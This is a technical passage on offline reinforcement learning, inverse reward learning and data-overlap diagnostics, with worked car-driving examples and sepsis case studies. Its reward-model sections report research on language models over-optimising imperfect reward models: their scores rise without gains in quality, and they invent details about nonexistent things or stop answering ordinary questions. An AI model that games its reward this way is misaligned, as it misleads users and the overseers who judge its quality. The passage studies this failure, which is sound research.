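The worst-case result for expert-only data does not rule out better results on particular problems. Kumar and colleagues point to tasks with few *critical* states, where only a few actions are good enough. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes, but it has to be precise at a narrow doorway. An algorithm that uses rewards can learn that many actions in the room are fine, whereas a cloned policy is trained to reproduce the expert's exact choice. However, their proof assumes that every state-action pair appears in the data a minimum number of times, and data from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state does not meet this assumption.

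They also compared CQL with cloning in experiments. The table gives percentage success rates on three simulated robot tasks with datasets of equal size.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

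On expert data, CQL clearly outperformed cloning only after tuning, which used no new trials. With human demonstrations of hand movements, the two performed about equally. Tuned CQL scored 7 points higher than cloning at hammering and 7 points lower at opening a door. CQL's largest gains came from noisy data, which contain failed attempts as well as good ones. The learner can use rewards to tell them apart, while cloning would copy both.

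Guillen-Perez (2025) made a much larger comparison in *From Imitation to Optimization*, training policies on about 200,000 nine-second recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and testing them in simulation on 1,000 scenarios left out of training. The cloned policy and the CQL policy had the same network architecture.

| Result | Cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.3% | 54.4% |
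| Collision | 31.1% | 4.1% |
| Off the road | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The gap is far too large to be due to chance in which scenarios were tested. Guillen-Perez describes the learning method as the only difference between the two policies, but CQL also received a hand-designed reward. This reward increases with speed along the intended route and decreases with distance from that route, closing in on the vehicle ahead, and harsh acceleration or turning. The cloned policy had no such information, and the test counted collisions and completed routes, which are close to what the reward measures.

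The figures don't show how much the reward contributed, because they include neither CQL with a plainer reward nor a cloned policy trained with the same penalties. ChauffeurNet used such penalties with imitation, so they don't require Q-learning.

The reward cannot be the whole explanation, though. The intended route comes from the human driver's own later path, so the penalty for leaving it must be close to zero throughout the recordings, and the data contain no examples of a car drifting off and losing reward. When the CQL policy did recover, it must have generalised, helped by the next ten points of the route, which both policies received as input.

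*Mining the Long Tail* (2025) found that CQL driving policies did better on safety measures when they were trained more often on critical moments.

Park and Levine (2026) write in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that large-scale robot control still relies mainly on cloning, and suggest that human demonstrations are very narrowly distributed. A narrow dataset gives a value function few alternatives to compare. *MAC-v2* (2026) likewise treats cloning as a strong baseline on near-expert demonstrations that is hard to improve on with offline reinforcement learning.

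*Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds other recordings, such as undirected play and failed attempts, to the expert demonstrations. It sets the reward to 1 for expert data and 0 for everything else, so a policy earns reward by returning to what the expert did. The policy can learn how to do this from the extra recordings if some of them pass through the states where it needs to recover.

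## Why expert behaviour leaves rewards elsewhere undetermined

Offline reinforcement learning needs recorded rewards, which expert demonstrations seldom include. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from the expert's choices, but those choices provide very little information about the rewards in states the expert never visited.

In the three-position car example, suppose the learner already knows that the reward depends only on the car's position and that a step in the centre is worth 1. Let e be the reward for a step at the edge and d the reward for a step in the ditch. The expert earns 100 by staying in the centre. If e and d are both at most 1, no policy can earn more than that, so the expert's behaviour is optimal. The recordings are therefore equally consistent with d = 1, which makes the ditch as good as the centre, and with d = −1,000,000.

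The undetermined rewards matter as soon as the expert's path is unavailable. If a fallen tree blocks the centre of a new road, the car has to choose between the edge and the ditch. Two reward functions that both fit every recording can lead to opposite choices. With e = 0 for the edge and d = −1,000 for the ditch, the car takes the edge, and with the values swapped, it takes the ditch.

### Ambiguity that better coverage would not remove

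Even if the learner knows what the expert does in every state, it can't fully determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any expert. Doubling all the rewards, or adding 5 to the reward at every step of a fixed-length episode, changes the totals but not which policy has the highest total.

*Shaping* has a similar effect. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, and add Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Over an episode, the additions cancel in pairs:

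[Φ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)] + [Φ(S₃) − Φ(S₂)] + … + [Φ(S_{H+1}) − Φ(S_H)] = Φ(S_{H+1}) − Φ(S₁)

If Φ is zero once the episode is over, every policy's total changes by −Φ(S₁), which doesn't depend on what the policy does.

Doubling the reward, adding a constant to it or shaping it does not change which policy is best. The ambiguity on the blocked road does affect the choice of policy, because opposite actions are best under the two candidate rewards. One recording of the expert on such a road would show which action is better, though not by how much.

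### The feasible reward set

Because so many rewards fit the same behaviour, Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021 to compute all of them instead of picking one. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. Their definition required the expert to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) requires only that the expert earn the highest possible expected total reward from the usual starting states.

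For the car, this weaker definition gives two conditions:

e ≤ 1 and e + 98d ≤ 99

The first ensures that moving to the edge and staying there is no better than staying in the centre. The second ensures that taking the fastest route into the ditch is no better either. That route spends one step in the centre, one at the edge and 98 in the ditch.

The weaker definition allows some strange rewards. With e = −100 and d = 2, a car that starts in the centre should stay there, because the penalty for crossing the edge outweighs what it would gain in the ditch. But if the wind pushes the car to the edge, it incurs the penalty anyway, and its best plan is to steer into the ditch. Lazzati and colleagues regard the states outside the expert's support as irrelevant, because a policy that is optimal under a feasible reward and copies the expert's actions never reaches them. As with the perfect imitator,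 this requires the same starting states and environment.

### Bracketing the set

The number 98 appears in the second condition because the ditch is two moves from the start and has no exit. The expert's recordings show neither fact. More generally, two environments that agree on every recorded state-action pair produce the same data but can have different feasible sets. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can learn the feasible set from such data, even with unlimited samples.

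They therefore estimate two other sets. The *sub-feasible set* contains the rewards that make the expert optimal in every environment consistent with the data, and the *super-feasible set* contains those that do so in at least one. The true feasible set lies between them, and no other pair of learnable sets bounds it more tightly. The data can include a second dataset, collected by another policy that takes the expert's actions and perhaps others.

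The table gives the two sets for the car.

| Recordings | Sub-feasible: certainly compatible | Super-feasible: possibly compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Expert only | e ≤ 1 and d ≤ 1 | Any e and d |
| Expert, plus a driver who sometimes turns in the centre and then follows the edge | e ≤ 1 and e + 98d ≤ 99 | e ≤ 1, any d |
| Every action in every position | e ≤ 1 and e + 98d ≤ 99 | e ≤ 1 and e + 98d ≤ 99 |

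The expert's recordings alone don't show what a turn in the centre does. It might lead straight into the ditch, so only a ditch worth at most 1 is certain to be compatible with the expert being optimal. It might also do nothing, in which case the expert would be optimal whatever the edge and the ditch were worth, so the recordings rule out no values for either. The second driver's recordings show that the expert could have reached the edge, so the edge can't be worth more than the centre. They still don't show whether the car can get into the ditch.

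Causal inference handles missing overlap in the same way, for example with Manski bounds, named after the economist Charles Manski. The analyst considers every way of filling in the missing outcomes that the data and assumptions allow, and reports the range of answers. For rewards, the answer is a pair of sets instead of an interval.

With finite data, the recorded frequencies are also uncertain. Lazzati and colleagues handle this with a pessimistic algorithm called PIRLO, which considers every environment whose transition probabilities lie within a margin of the recorded ones. PIRLO certifies a reward as compatible only if the expert's action is worth at least as much in the least favourable of these environments as every alternative is in the most favourable one. It rejects a reward only on equally strong evidence that the reward is incompatible. With high probability, the true feasible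 set then contains the estimated inner set and lies within the estimated outer set.

This guarantee can require many more trajectories, because it adds a term that grows with H⁶. In return, PIRLO can check the rewards proposed by any other inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, classifying each as compatible, incompatible or undecided.

### What remains with expert recordings alone

Lazzati and colleagues also prove a negative result for data that come only from a deterministic expert. Every reward function in the sub-feasible set then satisfies

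r(s, expert's action) ≥ r(s, a)

for every state s the expert visits and every action a. The recordings don't show where the other actions lead, so one possibility is that action a leads to the same next states as the expert's action, with the same probabilities. The two actions would then differ only in their immediate reward, and a higher reward for a would make the expert's choice a mistake.

A reward function that is certain to be compatible with the expert's recorded behaviour cannot represent a sacrifice. A driver who stops for petrol loses time now to avoid running out later, and a natural reward function would give a small penalty for the stop and a large one for an empty tank. But if the driver never runs out, the recordings don't show that driving on has worse consequences than stopping. Any reward function that is certain to be compatible with them must therefore give stopping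 at least as much immediate reward as driving on.

The simplest reward that fits gives 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others. This reward only restates the expert's policy, and it gives no reason to prefer any action at the edge of the road. Lazzati and colleagues therefore conclude that inverse reinforcement learning from such data becomes more like behaviour cloning and shares its limitations.

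Recordings of other actions can lift the restriction. If the learner knows where a non-expert action leads, and the expert's action leads somewhere else, then some certainly compatible reward gives the non-expert action the higher immediate reward. Most practical algorithms avoid the issue by using a further criterion to choose a single reward function from the feasible ones. Outside the data, the reward function they return depends on that criterion.

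### Degrees of compatibility

Membership in the feasible set is all or nothing, so a reward under which the expert is very slightly suboptimal is as unacceptable as one under which the expert is hopeless. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, replace it with a graded measure, which is the expert's shortfall under the candidate reward r:

max over π of J(π, r) − J(expert, r)

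J(π, r) is the expected total reward that policy π earns under r, and each step's reward lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the centre is worth 0.5 and the edge 0, so the expert earns 50. If the ditch is worth 0.51, the best policy earns 0.5 + 98 × 0.51 = 50.48, and the expert falls short by 0.48. If the ditch is worth 1, the expert falls short by 48.5. The feasible set excludes both rewards, although the expert is nearly optimal under the first.

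The measure also works for experts who are slightly suboptimal. It extends to large state spaces with suitable structure, where the paper proves that no algorithm can learn the feasible set efficiently. But it doesn't remove the coverage problem, because the highest possible total reward depends on where unrecorded actions lead. With expert-only data and a reward of 1 for the ditch, the shortfall could be 0 if turning does nothing or 49.5 if a turn leads straight into the ditch. *Reward Compatibility* therefore uses "robust" versions of the measure for offline data, which are similar to the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets.

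### Small errors and large losses

Suppose a learner settles on one reward function r̂, and a policy then maximises it. The loss in true reward depends on where r̂ is wrong. Let E be the largest error at each step, added up over all H steps. Any policy's total under r̂ is within E of its total under the true reward r. The chosen policy may look better than it is by up to E, and the truly best policy may look worse than it is by up to E, so

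loss in true reward ≤ 2E

A test on recorded data measures the average error. If a state-action pair makes up a fraction ρ of the data, the error there can be as large as the average error divided by ρ. For pairs outside the data, the average places no limit on the error. Lazzati and colleagues prove a bound of this kind in *Offline Inverse RL*. Their bound guarantees a small loss if the average error is small compared with the lowest visit probability in the data and the worst error outside the data is also small.

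For example, suppose the edge makes up 0.1 per cent of the recorded steps, and a learned reward is correct everywhere except at the edge, where it gives 2 instead of 0. Its average error is 0.002. The policy that maximises this reward turns to the edge at once and stays there, for a learned total of 1 + 99 × 2 = 199. Its true total is 1, compared with the expert's 100. An average error below 0.001 would have ruled out this mistake, because the learned reward at the edge would then have been lower than the centre's. If the edge never appeared in the data, the average error would be zero, but the policy would lose just as much true reward.

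As with Q-learning's maximum over untried actions, optimising the reward makes the problem worse by steering the policy towards whatever the learned function overrates.

### Terrain the designer left out

People who write reward functions by hand leave similar gaps. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it. In a new map with lava, a robot that takes her reward function literally may drive straight through it.

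Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the environment she had in mind. Let w be a candidate list of weights, one for each terrain type. Let φ̃ record how much of each type the robot crosses in training when it follows the written reward. The probability that w is what the designer really wants is then proportional to

P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the written reward, β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) sums the exponential term over all the rewards she could have written. The training maps have no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for every possible written reward. The lava weight therefore drops out of the formula, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before. One approximation treats the written reward as a set of demonstrations in the training environment,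 which turns the task into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

The robot then samples several lists of weights and plans its route using whichever gives the lowest reward at each step. If the sampled lava weights range from −10 to 10, lava counts as −10 and the robot goes around it. On test maps with 5 per cent lava, this robot drove into lava less often than one that took the reward literally. Results were worse when the reward was based on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

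A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar out of caution also avoids good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer further questions.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models often learn a reward from comparisons instead of demonstrations. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns to give each response y a score r(y) so that

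P(y is preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Unlike expert demonstrations, the comparison data include a rejected response in every pair, so the reward model can also learn which responses to score low. However, the data still cover only the kinds of response that somebody compared.

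*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats learning from preferences as a causal problem, which means reward models need overlap too. Exact texts rarely recur, so the overlap has to be in features of the responses, such as accuracy and length. If every accurate response in the data is also long, we can't tell from the comparisons whether people value accuracy or length.

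More comparisons of the same kind don't necessarily help. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The standard estimate of the weights converges to the truth as data accumulate, but only under a measure of error that gives little weight to features on which the compared responses barely differ. They construct problems where the policy that picks the highest-scoring response has an average loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one. The loss of a pessimistic version shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, provided the data meet a coverage condition.

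Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show how a reward can be accurate on ordinary behaviour and fail once a policy optimises it. In typical traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable *proxy*, or stand-in, for the true goal. They trained policies on proxy rewards in four settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language-model responses. In each setting, the proxy correlated with the true reward under an initial *base policy*, but the optimised policy earned less true reward than the base policy.

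They also prove a limit on the damage. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let c be the correlation between them there. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/c) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − c²) × χ²))

χ² measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies have moved from the base policy's. It is the average, over the base policy's visits, of (d_new/d_base − 1)². Suppose c is 0.9 and the new policy spends all its time in a situation that makes up 0.1 per cent of the base policy's visits. Then χ² is 999, and the proxy has to improve by almost 14 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement. If the base policy never enters that situation, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

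Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much true reward a given number of comparisons can yield. In their model, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution, so comparisons give no information about responses they did not include. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as √(log M). Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

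They tested this over the same range, using a large reward model in place of human judges. The best achievable gain grew about as slowly as predicted, even though real reward models generalise between responses and the theoretical model assumes they cannot. A formula based on log M fitted almost as well as one based on √(log M), so the experiments are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact law.

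### A measured case of over-optimisation

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured what happens when small language models train against an imperfect reward model. They used two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, with comparisons drawn from the same pool. Both predicted about 80 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly. Two larger reward models served as the standard of true quality.

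During training, the scores from the smaller reward models rose steadily while true quality levelled off. By the end, between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in score had no matching gain in quality.

The researchers then tested the policies in situations that the training prompts rarely contained, such as questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. The table shows how often the policies invented details about these, and how often they gave no answer to ordinary factual questions.

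| Policy | Trained against | Invented details | No answer to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before reinforcement learning | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama reward model | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Before reinforcement learning | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama reward model | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to specific details stated confidently, while the Llama reward model gave higher scores to signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look up the answer. The two models were equally accurate on held-out comparisons, so their accuracy did not reveal this difference. It may come from what the underlying models learned in pretraining, or from the amount of comparison data, since the Qwen reward model trained on 3,000 pairs matched a Llama one trained on 20,000.

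Missing coverage does not explain all of the over-optimisation. When the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model, formatting such as bullet points accounted for 35 per cent of the unmatched gain. Formatted responses are common, so the reward model's error on formatting is more likely to come from a wrong weight on a familiar feature than from missing coverage.

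## Measuring overlap between a policy and the data

An analyst who has a dataset and a candidate policy can measure much of the overlap between them before anyone runs the policy. Few studies do this. Of the 79 intensive-care studies in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, only 20 reported a check for positivity violations. A workable order for the checks is:

1. Estimate how likely the data-producing policy was to take each action in each recorded state, and test these estimates on recordings left out of the fitting.
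2. List the actions that the candidate policy may take in recorded states but that the data rarely or never contain there.
3. Compute an importance weight for each trajectory. Look at the average weight, the largest weights and the effective sample size.
4. Measure how far the policy's choices, and any other states of interest, lie from the recorded ones.
5. Describe the poorly supported region in words, and ask somebody who knows how the data came about whether more data would fill it.

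### Action probabilities

As before, π is the policy under evaluation and μ is the policy that produced the data. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) defines an action as unsupported in a state if π(a | s) > 0 and μ(a | s) = 0. For a single decision, the bias of importance weighting depends on how much probability π gives to these actions. In the three-position car example, the expert always steers straight, so both turns are unsupported in the centre. The cloned driver makes a wrong turn in 1 per cent of its steps there, so the total probability it gives to unsupported actions is 0.01.

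Analysts seldom know μ, so they usually estimate it by training a model to predict the recorded actions, which is behaviour cloning. If the policy under evaluation is itself a clone, such as the cloned driver, and the analyst uses its own network as the estimate of μ, the ratio π/μ is 1 at every step and no check based on these ratios can detect a problem. The analyst can detect the mistake by comparing the network's predictions with held-out recordings. The network gives turns a probability of 1 per cent, so 100,000 held-out steps should contain about 1,000 turns, but they contain none.

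### Importance weights

The importance weight of a trajectory is the product of these ratios over all its steps:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁)/μ(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_H | s_H)/μ(a_H | s_H)]

Averaging w times the total reward over the recorded trajectories gives an estimate of π's value. If positivity holds and μ is known, this estimate is correct on average.

The average weight is informative even without the rewards. Write P_π(τ) and P_μ(τ) for the probabilities of trajectory τ under the two policies. The environment contributes the same factor to both, so w = P_π(τ)/P_μ(τ), and the expected weight in the data is

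Σ_τ P_μ(τ) × P_π(τ)/P_μ(τ) = Σ_τ P_π(τ)

where both sums run over the trajectories that μ can produce. If μ can produce everything that π can, the total is 1. Otherwise, it falls short of 1 by the probability that π produces a trajectory that μ never would.

For the cloned driver, every recorded drive has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366. The shortfall from 1 is 0.634, the probability that the clone turns at least once in 100 steps.

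Many analysts look at the *effective sample size* instead:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations that would be about as informative as the weighted sample. For 1,000 recorded drives of equal weight, it is 1,000, the highest possible value. The formula measures how unequal the weights are. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the result, so the formula cannot detect the shortfall in the weights.

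The mean weight can also be close to 1 when the effective sample size is small. If one trajectory out of 1,000 has a weight of 100 and the others each have a weight of 0.9, the mean is 0.999, but the effective sample size is only 92. An analyst therefore needs both the mean and the effective sample size.

The common ways of using the weights give very different answers for the cloned driver.

| Quantity | Total reward over 100 steps |
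|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory estimate | 36.6 |
| Per-decision estimate | 63.4 |
| Self-normalised estimate | 100 |
| True value if the clone's edge rule is wrong | 63.4 |
| True value if the clone's edge rule is right | 99.0 |

Whole-trajectory weighting multiplies each drive's total reward of 100 by 0.366, which amounts to giving any drive with a turn a value of zero. Per-decision weighting multiplies each reward only by the ratios for the actions that could have affected it. The reward at step t gets the weight 0.99^(t−1), so steps before the first turn count in full and later steps count as zero. This happens to be correct if the clone never gets back from the edge. Self-normalised estimation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of drives, which amounts to assuming that the drives missing from the data would go as well as the recorded ones.

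The average weight can be low even without a structural violation. In the earlier example, μ takes π's action nine times out of ten, so positivity holds. But only about one trajectory in 38,000 matches π throughout, and each match has a weight of about 38,000. A sample of 1,000 trajectories has a 97 per cent chance of containing no match, which would make the average weight zero.

### Treatment policies learned from hospital records

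Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, examined weights of this kind for policies that treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their data came from 19,275 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, each policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

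The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. This happened because most of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, while the data included no similar patients who went untreated.

Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned policy on 3,855 patients kept out of training. Because the policy was deterministic, a patient's weight was above zero only if the doctors chose the same action as the policy at every step. On average, 25 patients met this condition, and the researchers call this count the effective sample size. The formula above never gives a value larger than the number of non-zero weights, so its result here would be at most 25 on average.

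The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. A short stay gives the doctors fewer chances to disagree with the policy. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients.

One self-normalised method ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. Only patients who had received neither treatment had non-zero weights under this policy, and they had been at lower risk from the start. Patients too ill to go untreated dropped out of the calculation, just as the drives with turns do in the car example.

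Other estimation methods did no better. Without normalisation, some estimates fell outside the possible range of −100 to 100 by many orders of magnitude. A fitted model of the patients gave the learned policy an estimated value of about 70, although saving every patient would give a value of only about 50 at the average length of stay.

Some earlier studies avoided weights by plotting death rates against the gap between the doctor's dose and the policy's. Death rates were lowest where the two agreed, but Gottesman and colleagues obtained similar plots for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anybody. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that a policy is good.

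Some researchers recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors already do. Allowing a policy to take several actions in each state also helps, because more patients then have non-zero importance weights.

### Estimating the size of the error

Small action probabilities and uneven weights do not measure how wrong an estimate is. To gauge the error, Petersen and colleagues recommend a simulation called the *parametric bootstrap*. Kristin Porter, a member of that team, describes it in detail in the dissertation *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Porter, 2011).

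The analyst fits models of how treatment depends on the covariates and how the outcome depends on treatment and the covariates. Treating these models as true, the analyst calculates the correct answer from them, then uses them to simulate many datasets of the original size and applies the estimator to each. The average estimate minus the correct answer is the estimated bias.

In one of Porter's tests, the true treatment effect was 1 and people's treatment probabilities ranged from 0.001 to 1. The table shows how inverse-probability weighting performed on samples of 1,000 people. The lower rows show the effect of a common remedy for extreme weights, which is to move very small and very large treatment probabilities to a fixed limit.

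| Limits on treatment probabilities | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error | Bias estimated by the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 0.025 to 0.975 | 1.08 | 0.09 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.94 | 0.04 | 3.79 | 1.90 |

The tightest limits made the estimates look far more stable but nearly quadrupled their mean squared error, so an analyst who looked only at variance would have chosen the worst option. The bootstrap detected most of the bias in every row.

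The check did less well in a test with 200 people per sample and a covariate that almost determined the treatment, finding only about a third of the bias in the weighted estimate. The fitted model can have better overlap than the real world, so Porter treats the result as a warning sign and advises against using it to correct estimates. When there is a structural violation of overlap, even the "correct answer" under the fitted model comes from extrapolation.

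Porter also applied the method to 401 changes of treatment in HIV patients, to test whether certain mutations made the virus resistant to a drug. One mutation was present in only about four cases (1 per cent). One estimator gave it a very large effect, 2.85 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.14. The bootstrap put the size of the bias at 0.37, more than twice the standard error. Porter then recalculated the standard error by resampling the patients and got 2.77, so the data contained almost no information about this mutation's effect. For another mutation, present in 25 per cent of cases, the estimated bias was close to zero.

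### Distance from the recorded states

King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), prove that models which agree near the data can disagree more the further away we use them. Suppose two models give almost the same prediction at a point x\* in the data, and their slopes are never steeper than L₁ and L₂. At another point x, their predictions can then differ by at most about

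(L₁ + L₂) × (distance from x to x\*)

The steering networks f and h from the earlier ReLU example agree up to x = 5 and have slopes no steeper than 1, so the formula limits their difference at x = 30 to 2 × 25 = 50 degrees, which is exactly how much they differ. The limit depends only on distance, so an analyst can calculate it without fitting every model, but the actual disagreement may be much smaller.

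King and Zeng use the *Gower distance* to measure how far apart two points are when variables have different units. It divides the absolute difference in each variable by that variable's range in the data, then averages the results. The analyst can report the distance from a given point to the nearest recorded point, or the share of the data within some distance of it. Either measure can also trigger an alarm while a policy is running.

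The Gower distance gives every variable equal weight, so a decisive difference in one variable can still produce a small distance. Suppose a state has 20 variables and matches a recorded state in all of them except the car's position across the road, which differs by three times the recorded range. The distance between these two states is 3/20 = 0.15. Two recorded states that differ by a fifth of the range in every variable are further apart, at 0.2.

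Distances between states also ignore actions. When the cloned driver is in the centre, its state is at distance zero from the recorded states even if it is about to turn, so the analyst should compare state-action pairs as well.

King and Zeng also made it practical to test whether a point lies inside the *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data. A point is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of recorded points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Linear programming can check this without constructing the hull. Predictions are interpolations inside the hull and extrapolations outside it.

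A point inside the convex hull of the data can still be far from every data point. For example, if the recordings cover both carriageways of a motorway, the concrete barrier between them is inside the hull.

### Describing the gap in readable rules

A list of poorly supported cases is hard to act on, because a doctor or an engineer needs to know what kinds of cases they are.

*Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (Oberst, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) proposes an algorithm called OverRule that describes the region with good overlap in logical rules, such as "under 30 and female, or married". To belong to this region, a case must lie within the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the data, for example 98 per cent, and every relevant treatment must have had more than some minimum probability there. The first condition is necessary because a propensity model gives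 a probability for any input, and may return 0.5 for a kind of patient who never appears in the data.

OverRule first generates artificial cases spread evenly over all possible covariate values. It then looks for short rules that include the required share of real cases and as few artificial ones as possible. Within the region these rules define, it fits a propensity model, marks the cases where every treatment's estimated probability is high enough, and learns a second set of rules for the marked cases.

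For policy evaluation, the second condition applies only to treatments the policy might choose. Oberst and colleagues used this version to study antibiotic prescriptions. For a driver that always steers straight, the rule would be "the car is in the centre". For the cloned driver, the overlap region is empty, because it may turn in the centre, where the expert never does.

The user has to choose both thresholds. A rule that excludes the rarest 2 per cent of cases may exclude the few recorded recoveries from a skid, which matter most for a driving policy.

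BICauseTree, from *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues, 2024), handles a choice between two treatments. It builds a decision tree that repeatedly splits the population on the covariate whose average differs most, relative to its spread, between treated and untreated people. It stops splitting a group when the group is balanced or too small to split. It then flags the final groups without enough overlap and gives no effect estimate for them. The splits leading to a flagged group show who is in it.

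Because the tree compares averages, it can miss other differences. If doctors treat only patients whose blood pressure is very high or very low, the treated and untreated groups can have the same average. The comparison then gives no basis for splitting on blood pressure, even though blood pressure completely separates the two groups. Neither method accounts for how one decision changes the cases that come next.

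### When there are many variables

Adding covariates makes it more plausible that the data include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. But it also makes the treatment easier to predict, which makes overlap less plausible (*A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023).

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show how demanding the overlap condition becomes as the number of covariates grows. They call uniform overlap *strict overlap*, which requires everyone's probability of treatment to lie between a minimum η and 1 − η. Suppose η is 0.1, half the population receives treatment, and there are several independent traits, each present in 55 per cent of treated people and 45 per cent of untreated people. Each trait a person has multiplies their odds of treatment by 55/45. With 11 traits, someone who has them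 all has odds of (55/45)¹¹ ≈ 9.1, or a probability just above 0.9, so strict overlap already fails. With 100 such traits, nearly half the population falls outside the limits.

The general result limits how much the two groups can differ. If the covariates are uncorrelated within each group and each has a standard deviation of 1, strict overlap with η = 0.1 requires the average difference between the group means to be at most 2.67/√p, where p is the number of covariates. This limit is 0.27 for 100 covariates and 0.027 for 10,000. It is looser when the covariates are strongly correlated, because they then contain less separate information.

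These results also give a way to test strict overlap. Overlap fails for a given η if any classifier can predict from the covariates who received treatment with accuracy above 1 − η. Discarding people with extreme treatment probabilities restores overlap, but the share that remains is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η. If that classifier is 99 per cent accurate and η = 0.1, at most 10 per cent of people remain.

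### Images and text

Raw camera images and documents have so many variables that new states almost never overlap with the recorded ones. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 recorded states with 1,000 independent measurements each, and a new state comes from the same source. Each new measurement has a 999/1,001 chance of falling within its recorded range. The chance that all of them do is (999/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 per cent. A state that falls outside any of these ranges is also outside the convex hull of the data, so at least 86 per cent of new states from the same source count as extrapolations. Pixels are not independent, which reduces the problem, but a test that flags most familiar images is of little use for detecting unfamiliar ones.

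The alternative is to compare summaries, such as the internal features of a trained network. D'Amour and colleagues show that overlap in the summary implies overlap in the full data if the summary contains everything in the covariates that helps predict the treatment. To estimate the treatment's effect, the summary must also be sufficient for exchangeability.

A summary can satisfy the first requirement and still omit a dangerous difference. The car's expert always steers straight, so a network can predict the expert's action perfectly without using the camera. Its features may then be identical for the centre and the edge, which would put the edge at distance zero from the recordings. Similarly, a text summary that mostly captures the topic could place an instruction to delete a file close to an instruction to keep it.

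Coarse summaries also affect which policy the algorithm learns. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and used them to learn a policy for treating sepsis. When they repeated the clustering and learning from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. No calculation on the data can confirm that a summary keeps everything that matters, so they recommend asking clinicians whether anything important is missing.

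### Unknown next states

A product of 100 ratios can become enormous even when each ratio is close to 1. The analyst can avoid this by comparing state distributions with the ratio d_π(s, a)/d_D(s, a) from the definition of the concentrability coefficient. If μ takes π's action nine times out of ten and the actions don't influence the states, this ratio is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 for each state-action pair that π visits, while the product over 100 steps is about 38,000.

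A classifier can estimate this ratio if it is trained on equal numbers of pairs sampled from the policy and from the data. If the classifier gives a probability c that a pair came from the policy, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). For example, c = 0.9 gives an estimate that the pair is nine times as common under the policy as in the data.

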